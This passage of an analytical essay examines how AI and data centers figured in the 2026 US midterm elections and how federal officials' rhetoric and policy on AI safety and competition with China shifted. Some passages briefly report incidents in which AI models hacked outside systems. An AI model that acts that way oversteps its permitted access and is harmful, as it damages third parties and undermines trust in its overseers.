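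A town that refuses a data center can also expect one to be built somewhere else. The town loses jobs and tax revenue, but its residents can refuse without believing that they are giving China the lead in AI. National safety rules would apply to every leading American developer, so opponents can argue much more convincingly that the rules would help China. Support for banning a nearby data center therefore does not show that voters would keep supporting safety rules through a year of advertising about China.

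Officials can also satisfy opponents of data centers without regulating AI models. Hinojosa's proposed law would require union labor, ban nondisclosure agreements, protect households from higher bills and give communities a say over sites. Shapiro's order covers energy, the environment and local approval. A governor could adopt all of these policies, campaign as a critic of the AI industry, and still oppose any requirement that developers test models or report incidents. Restrictions on data centers might slow AI development somewhat by making computing power scarcer, but developers can build in another state or country, and slowing them down would not necessarily make them more careful.

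Public opposition to data centers grew from a minor local matter into a political threat to governors within about a year. AI safety could become important to voters in a similar way if people could see who had been hurt and which decision had allowed it. Child safety already comes close, as the fight over the moratorium showed. Publishing incident reports would help with the more general risks, because voters would learn which company's system had failed and could ask what their representatives had done about it.

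## AI and the November 2026 congressional vote

On the day that 40 of 41 local measures went against data centers, Democrats won both houses of Congress. By November 6 they had 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, the party's biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*

Candidates' positions on data centers may have decided a few close races, most plausibly the Senate race in South Carolina, but nobody has shown that they did. There is even less evidence that a position on AI safety rules won or lost anyone a seat. These effects are hard to measure because many Republicans who had sided with the AI industry would have lost in the landslide anyway.

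### What candidates advertised

Party committees are not allowed to plan advertising privately with super PACs, so they post the messages they want aired on their own websites, where anyone can use them. Hashim and colleagues reported that the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect House Democrats, mentioned AI or data centers in its messages for almost half of the key races. The committee focused on Republicans who had backed a bill with $80 billion in tax breaks for data center developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime.

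The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, searched broadcasts and online ad libraries from July to October and counted 136 races for Congress and governor in which a campaign advertised on "tech accountability" (*The AI Election*, 2026). By its count, Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024.

The 136 races include some in which the ads were not about AI. The search terms included "data center," "big tech," "surveillance" and "kids online," but the group does not list "AI" among them, and a single ad was enough to count a race. Democrats ran such ads in 125 campaigns and Republicans in 28, a total of 153, so both parties must have run them in about 17 of the 136 races.

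Estimates of the spending vary widely. An NPR analysis carried by MPR News (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million on ads mentioning data centers between January and early September. After the election, the environmental group Climate Power put the total at $311 million, of which Democrats spent $234 million and Republicans $71 million, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Both figures come from the ad-tracking firm AdImpact. If they cover the same kinds of ads, about 85% of the money was spent in the last two months. Tech Oversight estimated only $60 million. The larger totals probably include the full cost of any ad that mentions data centers, even briefly.

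Most of the ads were about household costs and favors for rich companies. In Alaska, for example, the Democratic Senate candidate Mary Peltola blamed data centers for rising bills. A few campaigns talked about the dangers of AI itself. One Montana ad featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed called AI the most important issue of the election and wanted a ban on superintelligence, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). But he also tied the issue to jobs and affordability.

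Some outside groups tried to make AI an issue in its own right. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic super PAC that started in September, spent $4 million attacking four House Republicans for siding with the AI industry, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026). Guardrails Alliance, which favors regulation, ran ads against candidates of both parties. On the Republican side, a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats for their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

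Shaw (2026) reported in *House Dems' Super PAC Attacks Republicans Over Data Center Money* that House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, cast data center developers as villains while accepting millions of dollars from their executives and investors. Those donors may have doubted that the attacks would lead to strict laws, or wanted to be on good terms with the party likely to win.

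### The records of the Republicans who lost

Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster), using votes, bills and public statements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The day after the election, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "boosters," and concluded that members with the most pro-industry records were the most likely to lose.

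Thirteen of the 15 defeated Republicans (87%) were AI boosters. This suggests that their records hurt them only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who kept similar seats. Suppose that 60 Republicans defended competitive seats, and that 15 lost and 45 won. If 39 of the winners (also 87%) were boosters, then boosters lost no more often than the other Republicans did.

| Boosters among the 45 winners | Boosters who lost | Other Republicans who lost |
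|---|---|---|
| 27 (60%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| 39 (87%) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 43 (96%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Boosters are more than three times as likely to lose as other Republicans in the first row, but less than half as likely in the last. Even the first row's result is inconclusive, because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in twenty.

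Newsweek's comparison leaves out the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers, compared with 1.97 for Democrats, so pro-industry records were common in the party, but an average does not show what share of Republicans had one. Newsweek scored every member, so a researcher could calculate that share for Republicans in competitive districts. Including safe districts would be misleading, because members there nearly always keep their seats, whatever their views on AI.

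The count was also early. Democrats won 259 House seats, 44 more than in 2024, so Republicans must have lost many more than these 15, though some of those seats had no incumbent running.

Newsweek counted two boosters among five defeated Republican senators, which is 40%, not the 60% it reported. The 60% apparently includes Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom the magazine counted because of the AI money behind her campaign, not because of her score. Two out of five is little evidence that boosters were especially likely to lose, and five senators are too few to support any other conclusion.

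A better comparison would still have to separate AI from loyalty to Trump. He was the country's most prominent supporter of data centers, so a Republican who voted with him on everything would tend to score high on data centers. Voters angry with Trump might defeat that member without thinking about AI. The scorecard is also a poor test of whether AI safety matters to voters, because the parties' average scores were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but not on data centers.

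### Democrats who advertised on data centers

By contrast, Dave Vorland matched advertising data with the election results and found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason reported the finding but not the size of the difference.

Candidates buy the most advertising where they might lose, which could produce this result even if the ads worked. Tech Oversight found the kind of ad it studied in 74% of the Republican-held districts that Democrats considered their best targets and in 86% of the toss-up Senate races. If a Democrat in a safe Chicago district won 75% of the vote without mentioning data centers, and another won 51% in a toss-up district after running ads about them, the ads would appear to have lowered the Democratic vote share by 24 points.

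Comparing each result with the 2024 vote in the same district would remove much but not all of this distortion, because Republicans also spend heavily in toss-up districts, and a Democrat who is behind has more reason to try a new message.

In the Reason article, Britschgi suggests another explanation, that both parties had turned against data centers. NPR found that they made largely the same argument, that the facilities got too many tax breaks, raised electricity bills and needed reining in. El-Sayed's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, called for a one-year moratorium in Michigan, and Representative Tom Barrett attacked "big tech billionaires," according to Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026). A voter who hates data centers has no reason to switch parties if both candidates promise to restrict them.

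An issue can therefore change what candidates promise without changing who wins. If Rogers would have lost votes by defending data centers, then voters influenced him even though the candidates no longer differed on the issue. A study of only wins and losses would not detect this influence.

Comparing counties within the same district is a fairer test of the ads. Television stations' broadcast areas do not follow district lines, so voters in neighboring counties can see very different numbers of ads about the same two candidates. If Democrats gained more in the counties where more ads about data centers aired, the ads probably helped.

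### South Carolina and Ohio

South Carolina is the best case for the view that data centers changed a result, because the candidates openly disagreed about them. Darline Graham had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat and had Trump's support. She favored building more data centers and argued that the industry mattered to American technological competitiveness, according to WSOC TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews' victory in South Carolina* (2026). Her Democratic opponent, the pediatrician Annie Andrews, promised that "if a community says no, the answer is no."

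Thirteen of the state's counties had already imposed moratoriums on data centers since January, six of them in September, according to OToole's *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail* (2026). By the end of that month, Andrews's campaign had a website called *Data Center Darline* (2026), which quoted Graham as saying "I just said I'm for data centers." The site blamed her for tax breaks worth nearly $70 billion and noted that a pro-AI super PAC had spent over $1.1 million to elect her. Newsweek later put the AI money behind her at $4.5 million. A week before the election, Andrews was campaigning for a two-year moratorium, according to ABC Columbia's *U.S. Senate Democratic Nominee Dr. Annie Andrews calls for data center moratorium* (2026).

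Andrews led about 51% to 47% with 86% of the expected vote counted, according to Raw Story's *Stunning upset in deep red South Carolina* (2026). No Democrat had won a Senate race in the state since 1998 (Hunter, *Annie Andrews pulls off stunning Senate upset in South Carolina*, 2026). Trump had carried the state by 17.9 points in 2024, and Lindsey Graham had won by 10.3 in 2020 (Silverman and Frank, *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*, 2026).

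Andrews led Graham by four points, so data centers decided the race if about 2% of voters chose Andrews over Graham because of them. Even then, data centers would be a minor reason for the result, accounting for only 4 of the roughly 22 points by which the state moved toward the Democrats after 2024.

It is not known whether there were that many. WSOC TV interviewed one voter, Preston Stegall of Rock Hill, who came to the polls because he worried about what AI could do to his creative work. He opposed both AI and data centers, but the station did not report how he would otherwise have voted. Graham was also an unelected newcomer closely tied to an unpopular president. *S.C. Succession* (Folks, 2026) described the candidates fighting over social issues too, and Democrats were gaining almost everywhere. Any of these factors could have swayed 2% of voters.

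Graham's defeat at least shows that a candidate could make the competitiveness argument openly in a conservative state and lose. But she used it to defend data centers, so Andrews could respond by talking about electricity bills and local control. Those responses would not help a candidate defend AI safety rules against the same argument.

In Ohio, Republicans thought data centers were losing them votes. In August, the party's Senate campaign committee told AI companies in a private memo that attacks on Senator Jon Husted over data centers were working (Isenstadt, 2026, *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*). His opponent, Sherrod Brown, had spent millions of dollars on ads calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio," and a Fox News poll had Brown ahead by 8 points. Husted then sponsored a bill to stop data centers from passing the cost of grid upgrades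 on to households, but the bill failed and he lost the election.

The memo is useful evidence of what party officials believed, but they had a reason to exaggerate because they wanted the companies to pay for a campaign to improve the industry's image. Brown was also a former senator running in a very good year for Democrats. The committee predicted that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, "politicians across the country will take notice." That could happen even if data centers were not the cause. Officials deciding in 2027 whether to support the industry would have to rely on consultants' explanation of the loss, because they would have no controlled study of Ohio.

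### Experiments on candidates' positions

An experiment could avoid most of these problems by showing people pairs of fictional candidates whose positions on AI vary at random. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI, or a randomized test of a campaign ad about it.

The closest study is probably Lundgren and Tallberg's, which tested proposals to regulate AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Respondents judged three pairs of proposals on each subject, and the proposals also varied in whether the government or technology firms would be in charge. Respondents preferred safety over innovation, but this preference can't be converted into votes because the proposals weren't tied to parties, and party far outweighed policy in Leeper and Robison's experiment with fictional candidates.

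Battiston and colleagues varied what a fictional politician said about AI, but their results do not show whether anyone would vote for that politician.

Campaigns almost certainly have better evidence than researchers do, since they routinely test ads before airing them. Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would not have used the message unless testing had shown that it worked. But campaigns also copy one another and follow their party committee's suggestions. According to Reason, operatives in both parties told the New York Post just before the election that attacks on data centers were performing poorly with voters. Both claims come from people with a stake in the answer, and neither comes with data that an outsider could check.

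A useful experiment would have to be large. If supporting AI safety rules raised a candidate's chance of being chosen from 50% to 51%, researchers would need about 20,000 choices between candidates who differ on the issue to have a good chance of detecting the effect. They could get these by asking 4,000 people to judge five pairs each. They would also need to assign each candidate a party and positions on prices and health care, because real voters rarely choose on AI alone. A separate version about data centers would show whether opposing them wins votes that supporting safety rules does not.

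### Whether AI changed the result

The simplest interpretation is that AI decided almost no votes. Very few voters named it their top issue, and it was a small part of most campaigns. The ads were "all about the economy," according to a Washington Post analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Key Takeaways from Midterm Campaign Advertising* (2026). An Axios analysis in Political Wire's *2026 Midterm Ads Offer Clues to 2028 Strategies* (2026) attributes the Democratic landslide largely to affordability and health care. Wisconsin even elected a governor who favored data centers.

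AI almost certainly did not decide control of the House. Without AI as an issue, Democrats would have had to lose 42 of the seats they won to fall short of a majority. Its effect on control of the Senate is less clear, because Republicans would have kept control with the vice president's tie-breaking vote if four races had gone the other way. AI could have decided the races in South Carolina and Ohio, though the evidence is limited, and it is hard to name two more where the evidence is as good.

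The other interpretation is that AI helped Democrats by strengthening complaints that voters already had. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI issues, told Newsweek that "this election was about costs and corruption." Data centers gave Democrats an example of both, because their builders received tax breaks while households paid higher electricity bills. The pollster Anna Greenberg described them to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) as a "physical manifestation" of Silicon Valley's excesses. Federal candidates and groups discussed government ethics more in their ads than in any other election since at least 2012, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026).

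Some polling fits this account. The Democratic firm Hart Research surveyed voters in battleground districts for Climate Power and found that they preferred Democrats on data centers by 21 points at the election, after neither party had an advantage in August. Voters also said, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and the Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people. The shift toward Democrats coincided with the surge in advertising, but people who have decided to vote for a party often come to prefer it on other issues too.

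Four University of Massachusetts researchers argue in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) that Republicans' ties to the AI industry may have lost them votes. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community, so Democrats had many Republicans they could try to win over. The survey does not show how many of them changed their vote.

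AI may have made these complaints more persuasive without being necessary to them. Tech Oversight compares the 2026 campaign to 2018, when Democrats accused Republicans of rewarding a corrupt health insurance industry at ordinary people's expense and gained 41 House seats. If voters had been indifferent to data centers in 2026, Democrats could probably have attacked another industry and might have won nearly as many votes.

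The voters who care most about AI could still matter in close races, as Hashim and colleagues argue. But fewer of them would change their vote than the polls suggest, because many would have voted Democratic anyway. If 3% of voters put AI or data centers first, two-thirds of them are already loyal Democrats, and half of the rest switch from the Republican to the Democrat, then only 0.5% of voters switch and the margin changes by one point. That could decide a very close House race, but changing the result in South Carolina would have required four times as many switchers.

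Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who sponsored Colorado's 2024 AI law, defeated the Republican Gabe Evans in one of the country's closest House districts, which Evans had won by less than a percentage point two years earlier. But Democrats gained 44 seats in 2026, and almost any Democratic candidate could have expected to win the district.

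## How officials' language on AI and China changed from 2025 to 2026

Officials can change what they say about an issue even if none of them ever loses a seat over it. According to the low-salience argument, officials in 2025 were free to talk about beating China and disregard public support for AI safety rules. If so, they should have moved toward the public's position as AI became more prominent in 2026. Some members of Congress did, but President Trump kept rejecting restrictions in public until after the election. By then, his administration had intervened more forcefully in the release of new AI models than any state had.

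### The race with China in 2025

The administration set out its AI policy in the White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025). The plan opens with a statement by Trump that the country must maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." David Sacks, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed the introduction, which compares the contest over AI to the space race.

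Vice President JD Vance had made a similar case that February at an international summit in Paris, where he said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs, quoted another part of the speech in a 2025 document. The committee argued that the United States "must beat China in the AI race" and warned against copying Europe's regulations.

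The committee also claimed that Americans had rejected "European-style regulations" in the 2024 election. Few voters can have meant to do that, since AI was nearly absent from the campaign. When an issue is a low priority for voters, a winning party can claim a mandate on it and hardly anyone will object.

Officials did pay attention to the dangers of AI in 2025. The Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), also called for research on making AI systems easier to understand and control, and for the government to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. Some of what the administration did in 2026 therefore followed from this plan.

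Quotations can also exaggerate a change, because politicians say many things and a writer can easily pick the ones that fit. A count of how often members of Congress mentioned China, jobs or safety when they discussed AI would be better evidence. Without one, the safest comparisons are between statements by the same person or institution.

By January 2026, Republicans were openly divided over AI rules. *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Steve Bannon calling the argument "by far the most brutal fight in Washington". Several groups on the right were competing for the president's attention, so officials were hearing from allies who wanted stricter rules well before the height of the election campaign.

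In March, the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for a national AI law. In a press release quoted by FedScoop, it still said the policy was one "that enables us to win the AI race," but the framework also covered subjects voters had been complaining about. According to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026), the White House asked Congress to make technology companies pay for the extra energy they use, as Trump had pledged, and to address AI copies of people's voices and likenesses. It proposed no comparable duties to test advanced models, and it asked Congress to override state laws that imposed "undue burdens."

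The administration also needed Democratic votes. Its attempts to block state AI laws had failed twice in Congress in 2025, and Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) described the second failure as a significant loss for Trump and Sacks that was dividing Republicans. At a forum in March, Kratsios said the White House had to find a bill that could pass both chambers, and Sacks acknowledged that progressive opposition to data centers "has really been a struggle" (Mueller, *White House doubles down on AI bill*, 2026).

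### The June order and Anthropic's models

In early June, Trump signed an executive order on "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." It called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

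On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that, regardless of what the order says, the country now has a licensing system in practice.

After spending a year trying to stop states from burdening AI companies, the federal government took an American company's best products off the market for 19 days. This was a bigger departure from the 2025 position than anything officials said that summer. It was also more restrictive than California's SB 53, which lets a company release a model as long as it publishes a report.

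Voters probably had little to do with it. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. A politician who wanted credit for being tough on AI companies would have advertised the action. The secrecy fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, except that the government was imposing a burden on a company instead of sparing it one.

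Because export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners, officials could use them to restrict a dangerous model without giving up the claim that America must stay ahead of China. They may also have had a grudge against Anthropic. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a "MAGA bogeyman" and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. One action against one disfavored company does not show that the administration had accepted the general case for AI safety rules.

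OpenAI had already changed its position in public on June 2, ten days before the action against Anthropic. It had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied for lighter state requirements in 2025, but its blueprint for a federal framework proposed a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones (analyzed in Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Sam Altman met congressional leaders the week of June 2. When a leading company proposes federal rules, legislators can support some rules without defying the whole industry.

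### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte said it would promote innovation, protect Americans from "emerging risks" and keep the country ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Trahan spoke of the threats AI posed to national security and safety. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported.

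*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July the sponsors took the part on advanced models out of the draft and introduced it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of these models to have risk-management plans, undergo independent audits, report safety incidents and keep assessing whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Larger developers would have more duties. The bill would also set national standards so that companies would not face differing state rules.

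In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said that the bill would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI." He still made the competitiveness argument, but used it to support federal regulation aimed at a handful of large companies.

The bill's contents had changed more than its sponsor's language. Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, which required outside audits, and SB 53 later dropped that requirement along with others. Less than two years after the veto, a House Republican proposed requiring outside audits nationwide, and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, cosponsored the bill.

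A bargain over preemption would also explain the FRONTIER Act. Republican leaders needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and safety rules were a way to win them. Obernolte may well care about catastrophic risk, but a Republican who cared only about ending the patchwork of state AI laws would also have had a reason to support the bill.

### The September summit and the accord

In September, Trump's language on AI moved away from public opinion. Sargent (2026), in *Transcript*, a podcast for the liberal magazine The New Republic, said Trump's angry remarks about AI complicated Republican efforts to appear concerned about it. Republicans evidently thought voters wanted to hear some concern.

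Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month and urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were already discussing guardrails in private and had just held their first dialogue on AI. By the end of the visit, they had agreed to set up a channel for AI safety incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

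On September 29, five weeks before the election, Trump hosted the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House and signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signers were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. Some Republicans later wanted to make the accord law.

The accord is one page long and voluntary. Companies promise to keep "robust internal controls," hire an independent auditor to check whether those controls work, and have a board committee review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name a committee of about ten people to oversee it. The accord also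 states that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

Amodei called the accord "a start." Sacks, who had not signed it, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu took to mean that he considered the job done. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the recent incidents in which AI models had hacked outside systems.

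Brockman signed the accord, though he and his wife were among the largest donors to Leading the Future. He presumably did not expect the accord to lead to the kind of law the network was fighting.

That morning, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development or support calls for "guardrails." He said he would never "stifle the growth" of something he expected to matter more than the industrial revolution. He described AI as a contest with China in which there was no second place. When asked about cooperating with Beijing, he said he had not wanted to do anything, "because we're leading."

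Trump also signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Campaigners such as ControlAI want governments to prohibit superintelligence, but under the order the same term covers a chatbot that helps people use government services. Changing the term did not regulate the technology, and it may make the campaigners' demand harder to explain.

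### What officials said after the election

Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, published *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*. Spicer (2026) argued that the party had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if it wrote Trump's accord into law. This is the clearest statement by a prominent Republican that the party's position on AI had hurt it, but Spicer no longer held office and had no vote on legislation.

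Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on November 19, and the two agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Trump and Xi had talked about superintelligence without specifying what it meant.

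Seven weeks earlier, Trump had rejected the word "guardrails." He lost an election in between, which may explain the change. It could also be that a joint rule doesn't conflict with the competitiveness argument the way a purely American rule does. If both countries accept the same limits, neither gains an advantage, provided each can tell whether the other is complying.

Trump's administration kept trying to hold China back, and it tightened restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips just before the summit. Analysts had told ABC News in September that the two countries shared a risk from AI but would go on competing (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

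### Words and policy on one timeline

Most of the changes came before the election, so its result cannot have caused them. Officials may still have been reacting to polls or trying to avoid an expected defeat.

| Date | What officials said | What the government did | How AI ranked with voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The country must win the race with China | Congress rejected bans on state AI laws; Trump issued an order against those laws in December | Almost nobody had voted on AI in 2024 |
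| March 2026 | Win the race, but make companies pay for their energy | Asked Congress for a light national standard | 29th of 39 issues, after the largest rise of any |
| June–July 2026 | Obernolte: stop catastrophic risks and keep the lead | Set up access to models before release; forced Anthropic to withdraw two models; no vote on the FRONTIER Act | 2% named it the top issue |
| September 2026 | Trump: "never stifle" AI, and let companies police themselves | Signed a voluntary accord; agreed on a channel with China for AI incidents | Other questions found large majorities for guardrails |
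| October 2026 | Candidates of both parties criticized data centers | No federal AI safety law | Up to 3% named AI or data centers first |
| **November 3** | **Election** | | **1% said AI drove their vote** |
| November 2026 | Spicer: make the accord law. Trump: "joint guardrails" | Tightened chip controls; agreed with China on guardrails but published no details | |

Officials' language and policy changed at different times. The administration took its most forceful action in June, when AI ranked low among voters' priorities and officials were saying little about safety. In September, when the campaign was under way and the companies' failures were in the news, Trump offered a voluntary agreement and a new name for the technology.

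The US and China have not yet turned "joint guardrails" into a binding rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries' leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put that in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

### Voters, security and diplomacy as causes

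Officials knew the public was concerned. Rugaber and colleagues described the White House meeting in September as aimed at addressing Americans' fears about the technology. There, Trump said the companies would give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, and he predicted that data centers would become "very popular." Residents would notice these concessions on data centers, while the accord he offered on safety asked the companies to check themselves. The concessions match what governors did and support the view that officials respond to voters first on the issue those voters act on.

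Trump is also a useful case because he cannot run again. In Bouton and colleagues' study, retiring senators did not move toward the positions of minorities with intense views before elections, and Trump likewise kept to an unpopular position. But the comparison is imperfect, because he wanted his party to keep Congress, and losing it would expose his administration to investigations. He therefore had a reason to soften his language in September but largely did not, which suggests he believed what he was saying. Basu observes that Trump increasingly treated American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

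Security concerns explain the June actions better than pressure from voters does. The order's name refers to security, and officials restricted specific models, which does nothing for voters worried about jobs or electricity bills. By late September, officials had more reason for concern. Basu calls the accord Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet." On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

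It is hard to tell whether incidents or voters caused the change, because news of an incident also makes voters more worried. Arnold's account of Congress suggests a third possibility, that officials respond to latent opinion by acting to avoid blame for an accident that has not happened yet. An administration that knew a new model could be dangerous would then want to restrict it before an attack, even if no voter had heard of the model.

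Diplomacy probably explains when Trump adopted the word "guardrails," since he used it after meeting a leader who had been asking for safeguards since September. It does not explain why he resisted in September and agreed in November. The election result may have made him more eager to announce an agreement. Negotiations that began before the vote may also have progressed. The September announcement promised a dialogue by November, so a joint statement that month was likely whoever won.

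### Party competition and industry money

Before the election, neither party had a clear advantage on AI. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Bernie Sanders, called the issue "a true jump ball." Winsor reports a poll in which 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of large technology companies, social media and AI. In the same poll, 86% of voters considered it important for the next Congress to pass stricter safety standards for technology companies. Either party could gain by claiming the issue, so each had a reason to stop the other from claiming it.

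Democratic strategists worried that Republicans would attack AI companies before Democrats did. They thought Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator who had opposed the moratorium and might run for president in 2028, could outflank their party this way. Several expected 2028 to be "the AI election." Such competition can change politicians' language long before many voters care about an issue, because presidential candidates look for subjects that set them apart from their rivals.

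Some observers doubted that politicians would gain much by opposing AI. The technology journalist Reed Albergotti argued in Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* that Democrats had turned against technology companies a decade earlier and gained little from it, since people who say they hate the products keep using them. The data center votes of 2026 suggest that he underestimated voters' willingness to act against data centers near their homes. He may still be right about AI in general, which more people use every year.

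The strategists Winsor interviewed said Democratic leaders held back because of money, timidity, short-term campaign incentives and old economic instincts. Alyssa Cass, who had advised Alex Bores, said the leadership was "refusing to look more than five inches in front of their face." The strategists are not neutral, since they advise candidates for a living and favored a more aggressive campaign. But their account is consistent with the earlier reports that consultants told candidates in close races to avoid AI regulation.

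Fear of industry money can help explain why Democratic leaders said so little. It cannot easily explain why Republicans moved between June and September, when the super PACs still had tens of millions of dollars to spend and their November losses had not yet happened. But the industry's own position had changed by then. OpenAI had proposed federal rules, and all the leading companies were prepared to sign an accord that mentioned future laws.

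In September, Doescher (2026) complained in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* that Democrats had sided with the leaders of the main AI laboratories, who were calling on Washington to regulate the industry and slow development. If Trump had been following the industry's wishes, he would probably have become more open to regulation as its leaders did. Instead, he kept praising speed and self-policing. Other parts of the industry, especially investors and chipmakers, still wanted speed and self-policing, so money may have had some influence on him.

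### Whether the competitiveness argument is right

The competitiveness argument could be right even though a majority supports safety rules. The case against restraint, as stated in Doescher's headline, is that the greater danger lies in AI that is too weak. House Speaker Mike Johnson has said, in remarks published by his office, that America will win the race if industry acts as a "patriotic partner" and government resists "the siren song of control." Even a popular rule could be a serious mistake if AI will determine which country has the stronger economy and military.

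The disagreement is partly about what kind of race it is. Trump said in September both that America was "leading by a lot" and that there would be no second place. A country with a large lead could spend 30 days testing each model without letting a distant rival catch up. Trump concluded instead that the leader has the least reason to make a deal. This makes sense if an agreement would limit both sides equally, because the side that is ahead would give up more. It is a weaker argument against testing at home, especially if a dangerous model could damage American networks before China built anything comparable.

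In June, his administration took two leading American models out of use for almost three weeks and asked OpenAI to limit another, which also counts against the strongest version of the argument. Officials evidently thought that some risks justified a delay. After that, the disagreement was over how much delay to accept and whether Congress should write the rules or the executive branch should decide case by case.

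The chip restrictions before the Shenzhen summit suggest that the administration believes the argument, because they reduced American companies' sales. But Trump's record is mixed. In December 2025 he had agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than before in return for a share of the revenue. He probably believes in American dominance and also likes making deals.

### Forecasts of a stronger law

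The day after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Congress would pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027. The bill would include tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, and narrower limits on state laws. Hashim noted that Democrats had repeatedly called AI a top priority and that some had mentioned it in their victory speeches. Hashim also expected Democrats to have less need to compromise and legislators to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs.

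Hashim wrote that most people had not voted on the basis of AI, but that their votes would still decide what happened to it. If he is right, an election about prices and corruption could lead to the safety rules a majority wants, even though AI never became a leading issue for voters. SB 53 passed in California without AI being a leading issue either.

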